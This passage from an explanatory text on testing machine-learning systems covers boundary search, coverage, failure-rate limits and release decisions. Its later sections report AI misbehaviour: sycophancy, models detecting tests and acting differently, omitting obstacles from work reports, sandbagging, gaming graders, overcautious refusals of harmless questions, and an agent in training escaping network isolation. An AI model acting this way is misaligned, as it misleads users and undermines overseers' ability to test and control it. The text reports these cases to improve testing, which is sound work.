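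But this search can find only boundaries that the model has. The refund model should change its answer at $0 but doesn't, so a search between −$50 and $50 gets an approval at both ends and finds nothing. A tester has to compare the boundaries found with those the policy requires, because a missing boundary may be the worse fault.

Zhu and Bayley tested three versions of their search on 48 models that graded wine, identified poisonous mushrooms or predicted which bank customers would leave. The search took about 27 model runs on average to find one pair of inputs on opposite sides of a boundary. The version that changed one feature at a time succeeded in only 4% of attempts on the mushroom models, because a mushroom's classification rarely changes unless at least two features do.

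All these inputs were lists of features, so the midpoint between two of them is easy to define. The midpoint between two mushrooms, for example, is a mushroom with some features of each. But two customer messages have no obvious midpoint, and averaging two photographs produces something like a double exposure.

The search may also return thousands of pairs along the same boundary. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022) groups similar pairs, and a person then examines a few from each group.

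### Searching in a simulator

A simulator can show how close a run came to failure, and a search can use this to choose the next run. *Where Does Balance Break?* (2026) applies the idea to computer games, looking for the settings at which a game stops being balanced. The same steps could have extended the SMIRK tests, with the smallest gap between car and pedestrian as the score:

1. Start from a scenario, such as a pedestrian 40 meters ahead who runs at 3 meters per second.
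2. Change each setting a little in both directions. For example, make the pedestrian slightly faster in one variant and slightly slower in another.
3. Run each variant a few times and keep the ones closest to a collision.
4. Run those more often, since results can vary by chance, and make the closest one the new starting point.
5. If it lies at the edge of a collision, record it and stop. Otherwise, repeat with smaller changes.

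The choice of score strongly affects the search. All 25 of SMIRK's designed scenarios counted as passes, even the two that ended in collisions, so a pass-or-fail score could not guide the search. If the score were the remaining gap, the search would move toward faster pedestrians and shorter distances, and could reach the untested limit of 15 km/h.

The game-testing method stops at the first boundary it finds from each starting point. Testers therefore need several starting points, but each then gets a smaller share of the available runs. A search also cannot find edge cases that the simulator cannot represent. In SMIRK's simulator, every pedestrian had the same radar signature, so no number of runs would have revealed a person who was hard to detect by radar.

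### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how much of their code the tests run, since a test cannot expose a fault in a line it never reaches. In 2017, the creators of DeepXplore, a tool for testing neural networks, applied this idea to neurons, the small calculations that make up a network. Each neuron combines several numbers into one, and DeepXplore counts it as activated if the result exceeds a chosen threshold. Neuron coverage is then

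number of neurons that at least one test activates / number of neurons in the network

Suppose a network has ten neurons. If the first test activates four and the second activates three, including one the first also activated, coverage is 60%.

DeepXplore took an image and several networks trained for the same task. It altered the image step by step to make the networks disagree and to activate neurons that earlier tests had not. If two networks gave different labels to the same image, at least one was wrong, so nobody had to supply the correct label. Later tools measured neuron activity in finer detail. DeepGauge divided each neuron's range of values into sections and counted how many the tests reached, and DeepCT counted combinations of neurons. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of this research, notes that counting combinations can take a lot of computation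 in large networks.

Later experiments cast doubt on using neuron coverage to guide testing. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites evidence that higher neuron coverage does not necessarily mean finding more failures and can lead to less natural images. It also describes a study in which invalid images helped raise coverage scores. In another study it describes, tests designed to detect deliberately inserted faults exposed more real faults than tests designed to raise neuron coverage.

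Part of the problem is that an inactive neuron, unlike a line of code that no test has run, is not a definite gap in the testing. The neuron corresponds to no particular requirement, and activating it once shows little about how it will affect the output for other images. Arif and colleagues also object that neuron coverage does not correspond to changes that are meaningful to people, such as blur or brightness.

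NIST suggests measuring coverage of input combinations instead, because measures based on code structure do not apply to many machine-learning components. The shop's 11 tests cover 100% of pairs and 41% of triples. The shop can use this measure to see which combinations it has not tried, but not to predict how many failures the tests will find. Wan and Wang's arrays also covered every pair, yet they missed more than 40% of the affected questions.

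### Groups with a high failure rate

Testers can also search for edge cases in results they already have. They need a record of whether each test passed and a description of its input, such as the language of the message or the amount requested. A program calculates the failure rate for every group of inputs that share a characteristic, then for every combination of two groups, and lists those with the highest rates.

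Suppose the shop's assistant handles 96% of 2,000 test conversations correctly and fails 80. In 50 of the conversations, the customer writes in two languages and has already had a refund on the order. If 20 of those fail, the failure rate in this group is 40%, compared with about 3% elsewhere. The overall average doesn't show this difference, just as SMIRK's overall miss rate didn't show its trouble with the road worker.

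When Wan and Wang grouped their results by type of change, the worst combination for both Qwen models was a blurred photograph and typing errors in which a neighboring key replaced the right one. It caused failures in 4.0% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL, counting only cases in which the model had handled each change separately.

A search through many groups will also find some that look bad by chance. The shop's five conditions produce 15 single groups and 90 pairs. If the assistant were equally reliable in all 105, a statistical test with the usual 5% threshold would flag about five. The shop should therefore collect new conversations from any flagged group and check whether the high failure rate persists.

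This method also depends on recorded descriptions. If no one noted which customers wrote in two languages, the program cannot form that group. For images, software can group the failures by visual similarity, and people can then identify what the images in each group have in common. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* describes an experiment in which people identified the common cause just as well from five images as from 10 to 15.

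### Scenarios written by language models

The methods above vary conditions that a tester has chosen, but a language model can also propose the conditions. The shop could give a model its refund policy and ten past failures and ask for new situations that might cause problems. A second model would play the customer, the assistant would respond, and the usual code and model graders would score the result. The first model could then write variations on the situations the assistant handled badly.

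Three experiments described earlier, from 2025 and 2026, used parts of this process. Language models wrote the conflicting requests in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the borderline comments in Lee and Kahng's, and the tests in Rehan's.

These experiments show that models can produce many difficult cases, but not that the cases resemble what users will ask. A test's required result can also be wrong, as Rehan's contradictory tests showed.

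A model is also likely to write test cases about situations common in its training data. It will readily include an angry customer but may omit one who returned half of a set bought with a gift card, which a shop employee would know to ask about. Giving the model real complaints to start from can reduce this problem. Each test case should also list the amount, the earlier refunds and the identity check result separately from the conversation, so that code can calculate the required outcome from the policy.

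### Unrealistic or mislabeled inputs

The main objection to generated tests is that many of the failures may not be real. An image generator might turn a 5 into something nobody can read, or into a clear 6. If the model under test labels that image "6", the testing software will report a failure even though the model is right.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* measured how often this happens. Its experiments used five generators, including a version of DeepXplore, to produce images that a model misclassified. Two people then said what each image showed, and the results count only images on which they agreed. For handwritten digits, they recognized a digit in 96% of the images on average. For photographed house numbers, the figure was 81%, and only 38% of those still showed the original digit. One generator, Sinvad, produced house numbers that people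 could usually read, but just 9% were still the 5 it had started with.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) shows how the strength of the search affects this. The search started from generated images that a model classified correctly. In each of up to 250 rounds, the software kept the ten of 25 variants that came closest to causing an error, then combined and altered them to make new ones. The table gives the results for images from a diffusion model, the type of generator behind many image tools.

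| Images | Size of changes | Misclassified | Recognizable to people | Still showing the intended digit or object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | small | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| House numbers | large | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Pizza | small | 71 | 70 | 65 |
| Pizza | large | 73 | 73 | 63 |

With images of house numbers, larger changes produced more misclassifications but fewer real failures, four compared with 15 for smaller changes. A tester who counted only misclassifications would have preferred the larger changes. With images of pizza, most misclassifications were real failures at either setting, so the validity rate for one kind of image is a poor predictor of the rate for another.

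One remedy is to limit how far an input may move from the original. In the 2022 experiments, DLFuzz, a generator that makes slight changes to pixels, produced recognizable images at least 96% of the time. But its images are close copies of existing ones, so they cover a narrower range of cases. The researchers suggest combining the approaches by generating new images, discarding the invalid ones, and then making small changes to the rest.

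Automatic filters can discard some invalid images. Much like SMIRK's anomaly detector, the two filters tested in the experiments reject images that they reconstruct poorly. Their decisions matched people's judgments about 78% of the time. On everyday photographs, both filters accepted every image, including six that people had rejected. On handwritten digits, one filter rejected 59 of 99 DLFuzz images that people could read, mostly because slight background noise made them unlike the training data. Filters of this kind can therefore discard edge cases that the tester wants. They also don't check whether altering an image has changed its correct label, for example by turning a 5 into a 6.

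People can check both, and they should be able to answer "unsure". *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) separately reports the share of images that kept their label and the share that people could not decide about. A high share of undecided cases suggests that the generator is producing images outside the range the model needs to handle.

For text, rules can prevent many invalid changes. Wan and Wang's software never altered negations, numbers, question words or words shorter than four letters. Two people checked 300 of the altered questions and found that all had kept their meaning. When Wan and Wang reran the Qwen models' failures, about 90% recurred. They also reviewed 71 failures by hand and upheld 57 after allowing for synonyms and faulty reference answers. Likewise, before the shop adds a case to its regression tests, an employee should confirm that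 the request is plausible and the required result is right, and the shop should rerun the case several times.

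## How much a passed test proves

Suppose the refund shop runs 300 test conversations and its assistant handles all of them correctly. The assistant may still fail one customer in 1,000, because at that rate 300 conversations would include no failures 74% of the time. A clean run is evidence only against failure rates high enough that the test would probably have produced at least one failure.

### From zero failures to an upper limit

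If the assistant fails each conversation with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it passes all *n* conversations is (1 − p)^n. With 300 conversations, that chance is 22% at a failure rate of 0.5%, about 5% at 1%, and 0.2% at 2%. So passing all 300 is strong evidence against a failure rate of 2% but weak evidence against 0.5%.

Statisticians usually draw the line at the failure rate that would produce a clean run 5% of the time, and call it the 95% upper limit:

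(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. If the shop expects 100,000 conversations, its clean run is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 1,000 failures. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the shop needs about 3/0.0001 = 30,000 clean trials.

The 95% means that an assistant with a failure rate above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. The true rate may be far lower than the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of it. A stricter 99% convention raises the limit to about 4.6/n.

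A run with a failure or two can still support a limit, but it takes more trials:

| Failures in *n* trials | 95% upper limit | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

The formula doesn't hold if the shop repeats the whole run until it gets one with no failures. An assistant that fails 1% of conversations has only a 5% chance of passing 300 in a row, but it has about an even chance of doing so at least once in 14 such runs. If the shop changes the prompt after a failure, it has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

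### Miles of driving

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organization RAND, applied this calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher death rate, testers would have to drive them 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

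Even that distance is optimistic, because cars exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths over it on average and would pass the test only 5% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far the cars would have to drive if some deaths occurred. To measure a rate to within 20%, a tester needs to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures, however many trials that takes. This would require 8.8 billion miles for deaths at the human rate, and about 9,600 conversations for a refund assistant that fails 1% of the time.

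Showing that the cars are safer than people takes even longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. If it were 5% lower, the test would require 215 billion miles.

Testing for more common events takes much less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars do no worse. The fleet could drive that far in two months.

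Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is close to RAND's figure of 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only to miles without a death. Waymo's record is more informative about serious injuries, which are more frequent than deaths. In 220 million miles through March, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes, according to Quartz (2026).

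The cars drove these miles in service, so the data could not have informed the decision to deploy them. Waymo calls the data retrospective validation and, like SMIRK's makers, uses a safety case to judge whether its system is ready. Quartz also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped.

### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Developers of language models face the same problem of scale, since they may test a model on thousands of messages before releasing it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them Anthropic researchers, tried to forecast failures from a test in which none occurred. Their method relies on the fact that a model may answer the same message safely most of the time and harmfully once in a while. A message's elicitation probability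 is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behavior.

A pass conceals the difference between a message with an elicitation probability of one in a billion and one with a probability of 1%. The method measures that difference:

1. Collect test messages of the kind the model will receive after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each one, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model produces a particular harmful sentence.
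3. Take the ten messages with the highest probabilities and fit a curve that relates the size of a probability to how rarely a message reaches it.
4. Extend the curve to the number of messages expected after release.

If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one message in *n* reaches, the curve has the form

−log Q(n) = K · n^(−β)

where *K* and β come from the fit. Each tenfold increase in *n* then multiplies the logarithm of Q(n) by the same factor. Suppose one message in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of making the shop's assistant reveal a stranger's address, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The base-10 logarithms are −3 and −2, so the factor is 2/3. The next two logarithms are −1.33 and −0.89. The shop should therefore expect one message in 10,000 to have at least a 4.6% chance of revealing an address, and one in 100,000 to have at least a 13% chance.

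Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers fitted the curve to a small part of them and forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger part. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close.

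A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true rate could be 1 in 100 when the forecast is 1 in 1,000. But the forecasts were more often too high than too low, which is the safer error. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the ten worst.

In most of these experiments, an answer counted as harmful only if it matched one exact sentence. This is easy to check but misses answers that give the same instructions in other words. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. Its forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed one half were right 75% of the time.

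Small probabilities can add up over many messages. If 100,000 messages each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99999^100,000 ≈ 63%, although no single message looks dangerous. Someone who keeps asking can therefore get a harmful answer without finding a prompt that reliably produces one.

The method still needs representative tests. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets from the same source, and they acknowledge that attackers may change their requests in response to the model. The larger sets were also at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, so a forecast for billions of messages would extend the curve well beyond the range they checked.

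### Running fewer tests

Tests of agents can be expensive, because one task may involve many model calls. A developer who changes a prompt every day may want to run only a fifth of the suite. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of choosing that fifth on ten sets of agent tasks, such as fixing software and booking flights. It uses published results for 12 to 101 agents per set to compare an estimate from the chosen tasks with the result on all of them.

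The best method for estimating an agent's success rate was category partition, an old technique from software testing. It sorts tasks into categories by features such as type, subject and length, then takes one task from each category in turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems in real software, its estimate was typically off by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random choice. But it did worse than random choice on three of the ten task sets, including a set of programming contest problems where it was off by 13.8 points and random choice by 4.2.

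Most of the saving comes from running fewer tasks, however they are chosen. Testing one agent, GPT 5.2 Codex, cost $225 on all 500 tasks, $47 on 100 tasks chosen by category partition, and typically $45 on 100 tasks chosen at random.

A developer looking for failures needs a different selection of tasks. Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate each task's difficulty on several scales, without running the agent, and then chose the hardest tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, agents typically failed 53 of the 100 tasks chosen this way, compared with 27 of 100 chosen at random. The hard tasks also cost more to run, $80 compared with $45. For $80, a developer could run about 178 random tasks and find about 49 failures, so the method saves little money per failure, though it may still save time.

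The hard tasks are a poor guide to the overall success rate. Agents failed about 27% of the full set, so an estimate of 53% is 26 points too high. When the researchers compared methods across the ten sets, choosing tasks at random gave more accurate estimates of success rates than any of the six methods based on difficulty. For the same reason, the shop should keep its edge cases separate from a random sample of ordinary requests. It can use the edge cases to find faults, but the 3/n rule applies only to the random sample.

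### Success on every attempt

A single attempt at each task also doesn't show how reliably the model performs it. An agent that succeeds at a task in 75% of attempts has a 0.75³ ≈ 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Anthropic calls the chance that all *k* attempts succeed pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds pass@k. For this agent, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%. With ten attempts, pass@10 is almost 100%, while pass^10 is about 6%.

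Which measure to use depends on the product. A programmer who can try several suggested fixes and keep the one that works may care about pass@k. Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the same reliability every time.

The 42% figure assumes that the agent has a 75% chance of succeeding each time it tries a task. An average of 75% could also come from an agent that always succeeds at three tasks and always fails a fourth. That agent would succeed three times in a row on 75% of its tasks. The shop has to repeat each test case to tell these two agents apart, and it would look for different faults in each.

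Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families of four, and those in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. To calculate pass^4 for a question with *c* right answers out of six, the researchers counted the ways to choose four attempts that were all right:

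pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

If a model gets a question right in five of six attempts, the chance that four of those attempts, picked at random, are all right is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. Small differences between models also grew. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on single tries (97.8% to 91.2%) and by 29.4 points on the stricter measure (92.4% to 63.0%). Refusals to answer harmless questions accounted for 4.4 points of Opus 5.5's shortfall.

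On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. GPT-6.2 Astra mostly got the same questions wrong each time, since it answered 97.5% of questions correctly four times in a row, almost as many as on a single try.

These scores do not show how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of the models they used to write the exam had failed. However, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out later. People working without tools correctly answered 91% of the original questions in the families, but nobody tested them on repeated attempts or on the variants, so the results do not show that people would be more consistent.

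### What breaks the calculation

The 3/n rule assumes that every failure gets noticed. When the shop compared its model grader with people earlier, the grader caught only four of ten bad replies. If the grader catches 40% of failures, 300 trials with no detected failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1% / 0.4 = 2.5%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the shop reached 300 by running its seven original test cases about 43 times each, it has learned how reliable the assistant is on those seven requests and little about any others. At worst, every repetition gives the same result, and the shop has only seven useful trials. The limit from the exact formula is then 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 35%.

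Reworded versions of a request fall between these extremes. A standard correction for *n* trials in groups of *m* is

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

where *r* measures how strongly results within a group resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical results. Kelly and colleagues found values of 0.09 to 0.20 for questions in the same family among the 12 best models. At 0.2, 300 conversations in groups of four count as about 188, which raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

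Results from repeated attempts at the same question are much more alike than independent trials would be. GPT-6.2 Astra answered correctly 97.8% of the time and got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If the 16 answers in each family had been independent, the second figure would have been about 70% (0.978^16). Treating related trials as independent can therefore make a model look less consistent than it is, and make a run without failures look like stronger evidence than it is.

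Different models can also fail in the same place. In one family of four spatial-reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions drew 11 wrong answers in total. A team that tests three models that all pass should not count the results as three independent checks of its test cases.

Differences between the tests and real use are harder to correct for. Suppose the shop's 300 test conversations are all in one language, but 10% of its customers mix two. If the assistant fails 40% of those customers, it fails at least 4% of all conversations, which is four times the limit the shop calculated. Running 30,000 more tests in the same language would lower the calculated limit but leave the failure rate unchanged. The shop can reduce this problem by drawing tests at random from a trial with real customers, and by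 drawing new ones when its customers or policies change.

A clean run also proves less if test items leaked into the training data. If the model trained on 100 of the shop's 300 test conversations, only the other 200 are evidence about new requests, and the limit rises to 1.5%. The shop usually cannot tell which conversations to exclude, because developers of language models rarely publish their training data. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions and keep the rest private so that developers cannot train on them.

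Finally, the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. In their reasoning before answering, language models sometimes write that a task looks like a test. Suppose every order number in the shop's test database begins with 000. If the assistant always verifies identity when it sees such a number but sometimes skips the check with real ones, the shop could run 30,000 trials without a failure and learn almost nothing about the failure rate with customers.

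The shop can look for this with an invariance test, replacing the artificial order numbers with realistic ones and checking whether the assistant's behavior changes. It can also build test conversations from real ones, with names and addresses altered. A change in behavior would reveal the problem, but finding no change would rule out only the clues the shop thought to remove.

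## The decision to release

Most models replace an earlier version, so deciding whether to release one usually begins with comparing the two. A higher average score is not enough to justify release, because the new version may fail on requests that the old one handled well.

### New failures behind a better average

Suppose the refund shop retrains its two-number model, and the amount above which it refuses refunds drops from $102 to $99. The shop tries both versions on 1,000 requests. Sixty ask for between $100.01 and $102, which the old version wrongly approves and the new one refuses. Another 30 are for $99.99 items, which the new version wrongly refuses.

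| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 910 | 30 |
| Old version wrong | 60 | 0 |

Accuracy rises from 94% to 97%, which halves the errors. But every customer who returns a $99.99 item now gets a refusal, and none did before. The employees had probably learned to watch for overpayments of a dollar or two, but they have no reason to expect the new fault.

The improvement is unlikely to be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the 90 changed results would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 30 only about 0.2% of the time. But whether the 30 new errors are acceptable depends on what they are. If the new version fixes 60 clumsy replies but sends 30 payments to strangers, it is worse than the old one.

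A programmer who edits one line of ordinary code can often work out which behavior depends on it. Retraining changes all of a model's parameters at once, which is why Panichella and Liem likened a new version to a rewrite by another team. Developers therefore need a regression suite and have to compare the versions case by case. Anthropic's guide recommends a pass rate close to 100% on such a suite.

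Some of a language model's test results will change between runs even if the model hasn't changed. If 100 cases each pass half the time, about 25 will appear broken and about 25 fixed when the same version is run a second time. Testers can measure this variation by running the old version twice, then repeat each newly broken case several times on both versions. A case that passes five times out of five on the old version and never on the new one is a real regression.

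Old conversations can serve as regression tests too. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations, with privacy protections, and has the candidate model write the replies. The method exposed one unwanted behavior before a release, and it made models less likely to recognize that they were in a test. But it can only replay what people asked the previous model, and users may ask a more capable one for different things.

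OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 shows the same mixture of results in a large model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the report on testing that OpenAI publishes with a model. On most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, Astra and Sol did about as well as the previous Astra. However, they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports on finished work, which left users who relied on those reports worse off. They had also become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules, so OpenAI adjusted which requests the models refuse.

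### Release thresholds

A release threshold is a test result, fixed in advance, that the model must reach. One threshold on the average would have let the $99.99 fault through. For its language-model assistant, the shop could set four conditions:

1. The assistant handles at least 95% of a random sample of ordinary requests correctly.
2. It never pays over the limit or reveals an unverified customer's order in repeated trials of the cases that test for this.
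3. No group of requests, such as those in two languages, does clearly worse than under the old version.
4. An employee has read every newly broken case and judged it tolerable.

The person who applies these conditions should not be the one who built the assistant and wants to see it in use.

Developers of the most capable models also use thresholds where a high score makes release harder. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities, such as hacking, into levels. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. This level means that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a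 person guiding each step.

The framework also assigns the decision entirely to people within OpenAI. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes similar parts in other developers' policies, including conditions for halting development and plans for tests before and after release.

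Companies can change their written thresholds. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI reserved the option to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk did not rise. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that by August 2026, OpenAI considered the original framework, most of which dates from December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. Revising an outdated threshold is sensible, but a company with a finished model awaiting release has a motive to loosen it.

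### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, a pattern that researchers call sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied with slogans praising hunger.

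OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

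Before the release, the update went through these checks:

- Automated tests of mathematics, programming, chat, personality and general usefulness generally looked good, including those that tested behavior.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and their ratings and habits suggested that they liked it.
- Safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
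- Experienced staff talked with the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said that it felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone and style.

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk for some time, and its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Some of its researchers were also working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

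OpenAI then had good scores and happy test users, but a few experts were uneasy. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then tested whether users approved, and a flattering model will do well in both training and testing.

After watching early use for two days, OpenAI concluded on Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could withdraw the model quickly because a better version was still available.

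OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with deception, reliability or personality block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgment. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, invite some users to try models early and publish the known limitations of each update. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

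These changes address the right fault, but a rule that lets testers block a release because they feel uneasy is hard to apply, because they may feel uneasy about many models that turn out to be harmless. One practical response is to delay the release until somebody has written a test for the suspected problem. In this case, a few dozen test conversations in which a user proposes something foolish might have been enough.

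### OpenAI's reviews in November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes a much longer route to release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed summary in Japanese, sets out three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections | What can stop it |
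|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolation | Isolation and monitoring | An automatic halt if monitors detect internet access, or a central stop order |
| Staff use | Employees' real work, with access to the internet and company systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | The review before this stage, or a pause by the company |
| Public use | Individuals and organizations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | The review before release, or withdrawal by the company |

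The classifiers are separate models that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage, and the board's committee oversees the process.

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Isolation can also fail. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever program the researcher has written.

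Before employees can use a model at work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of earlier programming work. For a public release, OpenAI adds more tests, a system card and, for the most capable models, outside testers. It also reviews the warnings that monitors raised during staff use. These reviews can hold a model back. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after alignment tests.

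The evidence for a review may eventually take the form of a safety case, like the one for SMIRK. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before continuing any large training run that rewards a model for its results. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict. This caution is understandable, since even SMIRK's narrow domain required a long safety case. But without a full safety case, reviewers can approve a model on a less complete argument than the aircraft industry would expect.

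### Outside testers

A developer that tests its own model may overlook the same things in testing that it overlooked in training. Outside testers reduce this risk, but before release they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the usual terms. Testers sign a confidentiality agreement and receive early versions of the model. Some also get versions with fewer safeguards, so they can find out what the model could do without them. Some get the model's written reasoning, which may show that it is underperforming on purpose.

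OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, whatever their results, and some decline the money. The company must approve what they publish, which it says protects confidential information and ensures accuracy. Even if both sides have good intentions, this gives OpenAI a say over criticism of its own product.

The 2025 account gives no minimum testing time. One review of OpenAI's methods took several weeks, but it checked the company's own experiments on a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. The Decoder also mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Access a few days before a fixed release date is much less useful to a tester than the same access during training, when the developer can still change the model easily.

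OpenAI has since moved in that direction. In September 2026, 杨 reported in *OpenAI新举措* that the company will admit outsiders during training and evaluation, where it used to bring them in mainly before release. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organizations that work on site: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit, but a long delay for a flaw in behavior could leave customers choosing a model without knowing about it. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership still decides whether to release a model, so a tester can object but cannot veto.

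Once a model is public, outsiders can test it without anyone's permission, and their experience is a useful check on what the developer reports. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than its predecessor, so its results may be a poorer guide to its behavior in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative reactions from users and describes the model as very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even if the user wanted something else. These are impressions rather than measurements, but they give companies good reason to try the model on their own tasks before relying on OpenAI's results.

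### Learning from a limited release

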